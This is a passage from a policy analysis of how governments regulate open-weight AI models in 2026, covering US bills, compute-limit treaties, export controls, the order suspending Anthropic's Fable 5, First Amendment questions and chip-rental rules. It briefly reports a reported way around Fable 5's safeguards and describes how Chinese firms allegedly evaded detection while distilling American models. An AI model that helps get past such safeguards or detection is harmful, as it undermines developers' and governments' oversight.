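### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July and lists no further action by early September. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. The Kill Switch Act gained another Democratic cosponsor in October, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917*.

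Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, in which Democrats control both houses. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a competing proposal in November.

### Treaty proposals that would ban training

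Some researchers want governments to agree to ban training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them, four of which specify compute limits. Two of the four would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵, and a third would ban it above 10²⁵. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²².

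A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out R1, Kimi K2 and the largest K2-Horizon model. Scher and colleagues would also forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, so developers could not get far by improving existing weights. The post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro almost certainly used far more than that. Under such a treaty, people could keep using the open models they already have, but open development near today's frontier would stop.

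Such a low limit would be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with the equivalent of at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A thousand H100s running at 15–35% of their peak speed need about one to two and a half months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that already had the chips could break the treaty in an ordinary-looking building. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory and find those already sold, rather than rely on satellites.

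### Three developers under the same rules

The rules apply differently to three hypothetical developers. The first is an American nonprofit that trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes it under a permissive licence. The second is a start-up with €5 million in annual revenue that uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers its model only as a download. The third is a large company that has spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years and has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It publishes the weights and also earns billions of dollars a year from hosting the model itself.

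| Rules | Nonprofit | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Act | Copyright policy and training summary | All basic and systemic-risk duties | All basic and systemic-risk duties |
| State laws | None | None | Frameworks and reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | None | None | All three tiers, if three-year revenue exceeds $5 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | None | None | Shutdown duties for the hosted version |
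| Proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | At the limit | Training forbidden | Training forbidden |

The entries for the start-up assume that Illinois's compute threshold, like California's, is no lower than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The nonprofit has little to fear from existing law, but it has to be careful about how it raises money. If it charged companies for a commercial licence while giving the model to everyone else for free, it would lose the European exemption and have to write both sets of documentation and appoint a European representative. Selling optional technical support would be safer.

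The start-up is in the most difficult position. It has no duties under the American laws and bills, but in Europe it is in the same class as the large company and could be fined up to three times its annual revenue. If its model is well behind the frontier, it should contest the classification, preferably before it publishes the weights. If the model is good enough to compete, that argument will fail and it will have to pay for testing and compliance staff. It could instead train its next model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of what it used before, and hope that the Commission doesn't designate that model anyway.

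The large company has the most duties but can easily afford them, and most of them apply to its closed models too. Publishing the weights adds some risk under the FRONTIER Act, because an emergency order would bind the company even though other people would hold copies it could not switch off. The company can avoid most of the American rules for its open releases by publishing only models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Muse Spark Open is probably already below that threshold.

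## Can governments classify or license model weights?

Governments can restrict model weights before publication but have little power over copies afterwards. The American government has so far mostly avoided restricting open weights. Its one export rule on weights excluded published ones, and its secret review of frontier models reportedly exempts American open-weight models. China, whose companies make the strongest open models, has drafted export controls that would probably apply to new releases. An American order against publishing weights would raise a free-speech question that no court has settled.

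### Three meanings of "classification"

People use "classify" for three different legal acts. A government can list an item for export control, so that companies need a licence to send it abroad. It can place a model in a special class, which in the United States depends on a secret test. Or it can declare information a state secret, which can make disclosing it a crime.

The United States has applied export law to models twice, through a January 2025 rule on weights and a June 2026 order against two hosted models. Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, set up the designation system. No government is publicly known to have declared a commercial model's weights a state secret.

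American law makes it difficult to classify a privately developed model. Under the ordinary rules on official secrets, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. It could classify a model that a contractor built for a spy agency, but not one that Meta built for itself. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design regardless of who produced it. In 1979 the government used that law to get a temporary court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Openly released model weights would be even harder to keep secret, because thousands of people can copy them in a day.

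### The 2025 export rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also added model weights to the list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence to send them to any country, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

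Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive the weights without a licence if they kept them in a secure facility outside China and other restricted countries. For nearly everyone else, BIS would refuse a licence by default.

The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad, if their data centres used controlled chips. Since nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, a French company could have needed US permission to send its own model to Brazil. According to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule also covered versions made by fine-tuning or compressing a covered model. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of the US claim to jurisdiction, let alone accept it.

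The rule excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. A powerful enough open release from anywhere in the world would therefore have exempted weaker closed models from control. BIS used training compute as its proxy for performance. By that measure, Kimi K3 would have exempted nothing, because it probably took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the rule didn't cover closed models that small anyway. If BIS had used test results instead, K3 would have exempted every closed model it beats.

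The security requirements make sense only for secret weights. A data centre in the rule's approval programme had to limit access to a narrow, carefully checked interface on any connection fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months. For a file the size of K3's, that threshold is about 100 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home broadband. The same guidelines end by exempting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

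The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

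BIS promised to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported in mid-2026 that it still hadn't published a repeal. Congress's audit office, GAO, decided in May 2026 that the withdrawal announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress first. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The entry for weights therefore formally remained in the regulations a year after its announced withdrawal, and a future administration might be able to revive it faster than it could write a new one. Even if revived, the rule would affect an open-weight developer only between training and release, for instance if the developer sent the weights to foreign testers.

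### Why export law leaves published information alone

American export rules generally do not apply to unclassified information that is available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Posting a file on a public website normally counts as publication. The exemption exists partly for practical reasons, since a licence can't keep a foreign government from downloading what everyone else can download. Without the exemption, scientists might also need permission to publish papers, which would harm research and be hard to defend in court.

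Weights released under custom licences like those of K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably still count as published, because the terms mainly restrict selling access to the model. A developer that limited who could pass on the weights would have a weaker case that they were published.

The Commerce Department could also narrow the exemption, because much of it consists of regulations that the department can change. In 2020 it did this for certain files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. Those files remain under export control even when they are posted online. The department could try to write a similar rule for the weights of very capable models, and developers would then need a licence before posting them.

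### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took its most forceful action against a commercial model on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did so the same night.

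Export law can cover people inside the country through an old idea called the deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive, which applied the idea to hosted models, as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. An obvious objection is that someone who uses Fable 5 receives text and never gets the weights. The administration had earlier withdrawn the 2025 rule as too burdensome, yet the directive restricted two models in a way that rule had not. The rule's guidelines for data centres stated that offering access to models through a programming interface was not prohibited.

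Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It reviewed a demonstration in which the method turned up a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and give clear, technically grounded reasons.

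Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but officials lifted the export controls in under three weeks. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's statement, in which Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return gradually. It could release Mythos 5 to American organisations and would coordinate with the government before giving the model to more partners at home and abroad.

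The directive worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies. If the company had published Fable 5's weights at launch, users would have had three days to download them, and switching off Anthropic's servers would not have affected those copies. The government could have written to American hosts one by one, but it would have had no practical way to reach copies on a server in Shenzhen or in an office in Lyon. The publication exemption would also have made it hard to argue that the weights were still under export control.

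It is less clear whether the government could have stopped publication. A letter sent before the release would concern weights that were still private, so the exemption would not yet apply. But the developer could argue that the exemption protects the act of publishing. No American developer has publicly tested this. The government would also need to act before the weights went online, when it might not know what the model could do.

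### How Executive Order 14409 works

Executive Order 14409 is supposed to give the government that knowledge in advance. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
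2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that standard.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of government systems, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
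5. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their own security.

The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is meant to let defenders use a model to find security flaws in their software before attackers can use that model to find them.

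An earlier draft allowed a 90-day review. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that even the shorter period can delay a public release by more than 30 days, because the period for trusted partners follows it. The order sets no limit on the length of that second period.

An open developer could follow these steps by giving the NSA a private copy and sharing the model with selected partners before posting the weights. The test could also cover a model below the compute thresholds, such as DeepSeek's R1, if the model were good enough at hacking.

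But developers can't plan around a threshold score that only officials know. With a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, they can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA tested the model with its refusals removed, which anyone who downloaded it could do. They also can't compare the threshold with public tests, such as AISI's simulated networks, to see whether K3 would have crossed it.

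### The unpublished framework and its exemption

The administration finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-weight or open-source models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by American companies.

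The difference probably matters little in practice, because the framework is voluntary and a Chinese company is unlikely to send its unreleased model to the NSA. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a policy adviser who thought the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Qwen.

The exemption followed months of lobbying. At a meeting in June, a representative of Reflection AI, an American company that planned to release open models, had asked for exemptions. In the summer, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted, argues that open weights spread AI through the economy and give Americans more control over the technology they use.

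A reply in Tech Policy Press agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but objects to the exemption because open models also carry foreseeable risks that their developers should have to reduce. The signatories mostly wanted to stop officials from restricting Chinese models, and they had less reason to oppose a 30-day test. If the review is meant to catch dangerous hacking ability before release, it is odd to exempt open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Whether the risks of the most capable weights justify keeping them private is a separate question.

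### Whether the review is voluntary

The order bars officials from reading it as a mandatory licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the order creates one anyway and that the framework is voluntary in name only.

There are good reasons for this view. Fenwick observes that the government is a major customer of many of these companies, so a developer that refuses may lose contracts. More seriously, Commerce may do to the developer's next model what it did to Fable 5. The order carries no penalty for refusing, but the directive to Anthropic gave every large American developer a strong reason to keep officials happy before a launch. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, also thinks the order, though voluntary in form, sets up a lasting review process.

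A Just Security article made nearly the opposite complaint, that the tests are a solid foundation for reviewing models but participation is voluntary. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting models before release as the government does with drugs. But a drug company can read the approval rules and appeal, while an AI company facing an unpublished framework can't easily tell what officials may ask for, whatever the framework's legal status.

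The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which tests models from American companies.

The review looks close to a licence requirement for leading closed developers. By all accounts, American open developers are neither required nor asked to undergo it, but they can't cite this exemption in court, and officials could rewrite the document that contains it without telling anyone. A start-up deciding whether to spend $50 million on an open model would surely prefer an exemption written into law.

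### The ban that Lambert expected

In July, the researcher Nathan Lambert expected a much worse outcome for open models. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) predicted that the next step would most likely be a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model meaningfully better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Given the usual lag, he expected a model to reach that level within six months, by 12 January 2027.

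Lambert thought an open model would soon match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos and frighten officials who had just started restricting closed models. Open developers had no company large enough to defend them in Washington. He also thought that once a review existed, officials would raise the permitted level of ability more slowly for open models than for closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their developers lobby better.

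By early December there was still no ban on open weights. K3, K3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark Open, all better than GLM-5.2, had come out since his article without any American order stopping or delaying them. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

The forecast could still come true in the five weeks or so it has left, but it already looks wrong about how officials would react. The event Lambert expected to trigger a ban has more or less happened, since GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro have come close to Anthropic's Mythos models in hacking tests. The administration had meanwhile exempted American open models from its review.

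Lambert suggested two ways to avoid a ban, and people followed both. The first was for an American company to release a comparable open model, so that the issue would no longer be only about China. Lambert doubted that Meta would do this, but it came reasonably close. The second was a coalition of companies outside the frontier laboratories, which the industry letter brought together within weeks. The forecast may have been partly wrong because others shared his alarm and acted on it.

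He had better evidence about Chinese models. His article mentioned reports of a possible order limited to Chinese models and government use, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that sanctions were "on the table". Such measures would affect most of the best open-weight models, but would not ban open weights in general.

### China's consultations and draft controls

China has more direct power over the supply of frontier open models than the United States does, because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all subject to its authority. In the summer of 2026, Chinese authorities consulted on limiting downloads of model weights. The companies kept publishing large models through July and August.

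On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

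The exemption protects K3, which is already public, but it may not protect K3's successor, whose weights will be private until Moonshot posts them. If the successor is on the restricted list, Moonshot would presumably need one of the simplified licences before publishing it. Approval within a week would hardly matter, but officials could also delay the release or refuse it.

The Chinese draft is nearly the reverse of American practice. In June the United States restricted foreigners' use of a hosted model, but its export rules do not restrict published weights. China would require at least some paperwork for new weights and would not restrict hosted use. A Chinese company already considering keeping its best model closed would have one more reason to do so, since it could sell access abroad without seeking permission.

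Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This requirement had not kept K3.1 Pro off Hugging Face by early November. The Chinese government also has reasons to allow open releases, since open models win its companies users abroad. But its interests could change if a Chinese model became good enough at hacking to worry the people who protect Chinese networks.

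### Are weights speech?

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to licensing the publication of model weights is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are licensing requirements or orders that prevent speech rather than punish it afterwards. If publishing weights is speech, a rule that requires official permission to post them is a prior restraint.

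The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. As Lawfare recounts, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him export either the source code or the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued and won, but later cases had mixed results.

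| Case | What someone wanted to share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1996–1999) | An encryption program and a paper about it | Source code is speech and the licensing rules are an unlawful prior restraint; the appeal court later withdrew its ruling to rehear the case |
| *Karn* (1996) | A disk of encryption code from a book by Bruce Schneier | The government could restrict the disk, though it allowed export of the book |
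| *Junger* (2000) | Encryption programs on a law professor's website | The First Amendment protects source code, but the government may regulate what it does |
| *Corley* (2001) | A program that unlocks DVDs | Code is speech, but a court may ban posting it because of what it does |

The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, before the *Bernstein* rehearing could take place. This was a victory for encryption, and supporters of open weights often describe the history as a victory for the idea that code is speech. However, it produced no Supreme Court ruling, and the later cases let the government restrict a program's function if it has a good enough reason.

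Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers can read each other's source code, and the courts relied on this when they called code a way to exchange ideas. In the 1990s some people avoided the encryption rules by printing code in books and scanning it abroad. A printed copy of K3 would take about a billion pages, and nobody could learn much from reading it. The *Lawfare* article that retells Bernstein's story uses the comparison to argue against a general right to distribute weights.

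Another article in Lawfare argues that language models deserve more protection than most software because they are models of human expression. On this view, the weights themselves are a form of "pure speech", and a restriction should have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government would need a compelling reason and would have to use the least restrictive way of acting on it. Under this argument, the government could still regulate a good deal, such as what companies do with a model or how they sell it.

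The comparison with expression seems strained for a model's hacking ability, which worries officials most. Weights that can be used to break into a company's network are more like the program in *Corley* than like a library. But the same weights can also be used to write poems and answer questions about history, and a ban on publishing them would stop those uses too. A court could reasonably treat weights as partly expressive and apply the middle standard from *Corley*. The government would then have to show that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than necessary.

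Preventing serious cyberattacks would easily count as an important government interest, but showing that a restriction would help prevent them would be harder. If an equally capable Chinese model is already on Hugging Face, stopping an American company from publishing its own would burden American speech without keeping the capability from anyone. The government would have a much stronger case for restricting the first model to reach a dangerous level than the second.

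*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. A censor must decide quickly. To keep a ban in place, it must go to court and prove its case, and the judge must rule promptly.

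By that standard, the directive to Anthropic looks poor. According to the company, the government gave no specific reasons for it, and no court reviewed it before the government lifted it. The FRONTIER Act would do better, because it would limit provisional orders to 45 days and give developers a hearing if they ask for one. Requiring the government itself to go to a judge within, say, two weeks would come even closer to the standard.

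A licensing system would probably need a new law. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and whether to require approval for AI models is surely such a question. Export law gives the Commerce Department broad powers, but it is not obvious that Congress meant them to cover an American company publishing its own work in the United States.

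Chinese developers have no First Amendment rights when they publish from China, but Americans may have a First Amendment right to receive their models. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If a court accepted that weights are speech, an American researcher could argue for a similar right to download Kimi.

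## Do American measures against Chinese developers threaten the supply of open models?

American measures could slow the release of new Chinese open models, but they can do little about the ones already published. The most serious measure, which took effect on 19 November 2026, limits how many advanced chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. American laboratories are also trying to stop Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models, and two committee chairs in Congress want to keep Chinese models out of government work. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba make most of the best open-weight models, so anything that slows them also slows the supply of open models worldwide.

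### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. In November 2023 it adjusted the performance limits and extended the requirement to Chinese companies' purchases anywhere in the world, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Official guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

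The US government has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the default refusal of licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, with case-by-case review. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training achieves 15–35% of that, a company would need roughly 3,600 to 8,300 H200s to complete the lower estimate of Kimi K3's pre-training compute in 90 days. A few large licences would therefore cover enough chips to train another open model of K3's size.

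None of these rules covered renting chips. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could therefore rent thousands of them in another country.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

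The November rule controls chips, and still doesn't treat renting out a computer as an export. A company that exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies that are based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance.

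That unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200 does about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ (2,250 × 16) ≈ 333 chips.

Suppose a data centre in Finland orders 1,000 B200s and plans to rent 500 of them to Moonshot. A seller who knows this needs a licence, but wouldn't if the plan were to rent out only 300. The owner can't avoid the rule by supplying 300 chips from each of two sites that share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Buying the chips for European customers and switching them to Moonshot later would also require a licence.

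The threshold leaves room for useful work, but not for training a new K3 from scratch. At 15–35% of peak speed, 333 B200s would take between 14 months and nearly three years to pre-train K3, going by the lower estimate. They could pre-train the smaller Kimi K2 in four to ten months. 8-bit arithmetic might halve these times. Post-training would be easier to fit under the limit, because much of it involves a model attempting separate tasks that a developer can spread over many machines. Some new models, such as K3.1 Pro, need no new pre-training.

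The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in America. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal open to dispute. The government is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

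The rule helps open weights in one way, by formally repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights. A future administration that wanted to control weights would have to write a new entry.

### How Chinese developers get chips

The table shows the main ways for a Chinese developer to get computing power, and how the November rule affects them.

| Source | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
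|---|---|---|
| H200s for use in China | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case |
| Blackwell chips for use in China | Off limits | Off limits |
| Chips for a subsidiary abroad | Licence | Licence |
| Renting from a foreign data centre | Generally lawful | Chips need a licence above the equivalent of about 333 B200s |
| Chinese-made chips | Weaker and scarce | Weaker and scarce; harder for Chinese designers to have made abroad |

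Chinese-made chips are not yet an adequate replacement for American ones. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China still can't produce frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants, and that it depends on foreign cloud computing as a result. The committee favours stricter controls, but the behaviour of Chinese companies supports its finding. They probably wouldn't go to such trouble to rent American chips if they could buy equally good ones at home.

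Moonshot wanted more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a model significantly larger than K3, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. In early November it was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It had also arranged to use Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia for $150 million, but dropped the deal in the week of the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

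The Indonesian deal was large by Moonshot's standards. On the cost assumptions used earlier for K2-Horizon, $150 million buys 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 3 to 13 times the lower estimate for K3's pre-training. Moonshot may have meant to use some of that compute for experiments or for serving customers, but losing the deal must still have disrupted its plans for K4.

American officials also accuse Moonshot of breaking the rules. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. The headline goes further than the evidence, because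 Kratsios published no supporting documents and hedged his claim about training.

The two parts of his accusation also differ legally. Acquiring the servers would break the export rules if the sale was unlicensed. But using chips in someone else's Thai data centre was generally lawful in July, under the position BIS had held since 2009. The government would have had less need for the November rule if such use had already been illegal.

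The second allegation is that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's B300 chips. It is based on documents that Bloomberg obtained and Moonshot disputes (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). With the usual eight chips per server, the deal would have covered 256 chips, which is too few to pre-train K3 in a reasonable time but enough to run many copies of it or do useful experiments.

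Like Moonshot, a company called Megaspeed is under suspicion. House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into whether it diverted Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nobody outside these companies can say how much restricted hardware has been used to build open models.

### What shortages cost

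The best estimate of how much the new rule could delay new models comes from Moonshot itself. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Longer gaps between releases leave users with older models. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches what the best closed models could do three months earlier. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months behind at launch and nine months behind just before its replacement, for an average of six months. If it releases one every 12 months, the average rises to nine months. That estimate is optimistic, because a company with less computing would probably also make weaker models.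 But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba release models at other times, so the best open model would be newer on average than if Moonshot were the only developer.

The estimate also depends on a condition that may not hold, since Moonshot could rent computing power below the threshold, get licences for H200s, or obtain chips illegally. And Moonshot has a reason to sound worried, because officials in Beijing might respond with money or chips.

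Skeptics of chip controls can point out that four years of them have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing nearly all the best open models. The gap between open and closed models also stayed fairly stable through 2026, even though the frontier was moving faster than before. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 despite being on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need special permission to receive American technology.

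Some go further and credit the shortage with making Chinese developers more efficient, as Moonshot's president has suggested. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* offers another explanation for China's success. Cheap open models spread through factories and logistics networks and generate data that improves later models. The commission, which advises Congress, says this openness keeps China "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", as quoted in The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The argument is more convincing for robots than for K3, which competes mainly in programming and office work.

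A shortage of chips surely gives a company a reason to be efficient, but there is no good evidence that it makes the company more efficient than it would have been with plenty of them. American laboratories improve their methods too. Finding better methods requires experiments that use chips. At Z.ai, final training runs accounted for only about an eighth of spending on research computing, so a shortage mostly hurts the experiments that come before them.

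It is also hard to know how scarce the chips were. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented Blackwells, K3's success is weak evidence of what the company could do without them. Officials who accuse Moonshot of evading the controls can't also treat K3 as proof that the controls fail even when they keep chips from developers. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but by less than the shortage of legal chips inside China would suggest, because developers made up part of the shortfall by renting. The November rule is the first serious attempt to stop the renting, and K4 will be the first real test of that rule.

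### Training and serving

A closed developer with too few chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model, because a chip can't do both at once. An open developer can leave many customers to other companies, which download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

The November rule does little to prevent this. If Moonshot rents 500 B200s in Finland to run its own service, they count towards the threshold even if all its customers are European. But a Finnish company that downloads K3 and sells access to Europeans is not obviously supplying computing to a Chinese company. The rule also covers computing supplied "for" such a company, so it might apply to a host that shares its revenue with Moonshot, but on the natural reading it does not cover independent hosts.

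With fewer chips, Chinese companies can train fewer new models, but they have more reason to publish the ones they finish and let foreign hosts serve them.

### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers also save computing by training on the answers of American models. Anthropic has led the complaints, publishing blog posts and writing to members of Congress about Chinese companies that used Claude this way before it cut them off. Lambert calls its campaign "the definition of regulatory capture", because Anthropic shared little technical evidence and would gain if the government banned the companies it accused.

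The American government has since made the same accusation. In his July post, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly.

In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks, followed with an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of requests since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

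According to the advisory, the companies buy access from grey-market resellers, known as transfer stations, which hide where requests come from. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When an American company blocks one route, software moves the requests to another. Other software checks the quality of the answers, in case the American company is deliberately sending bad ones.

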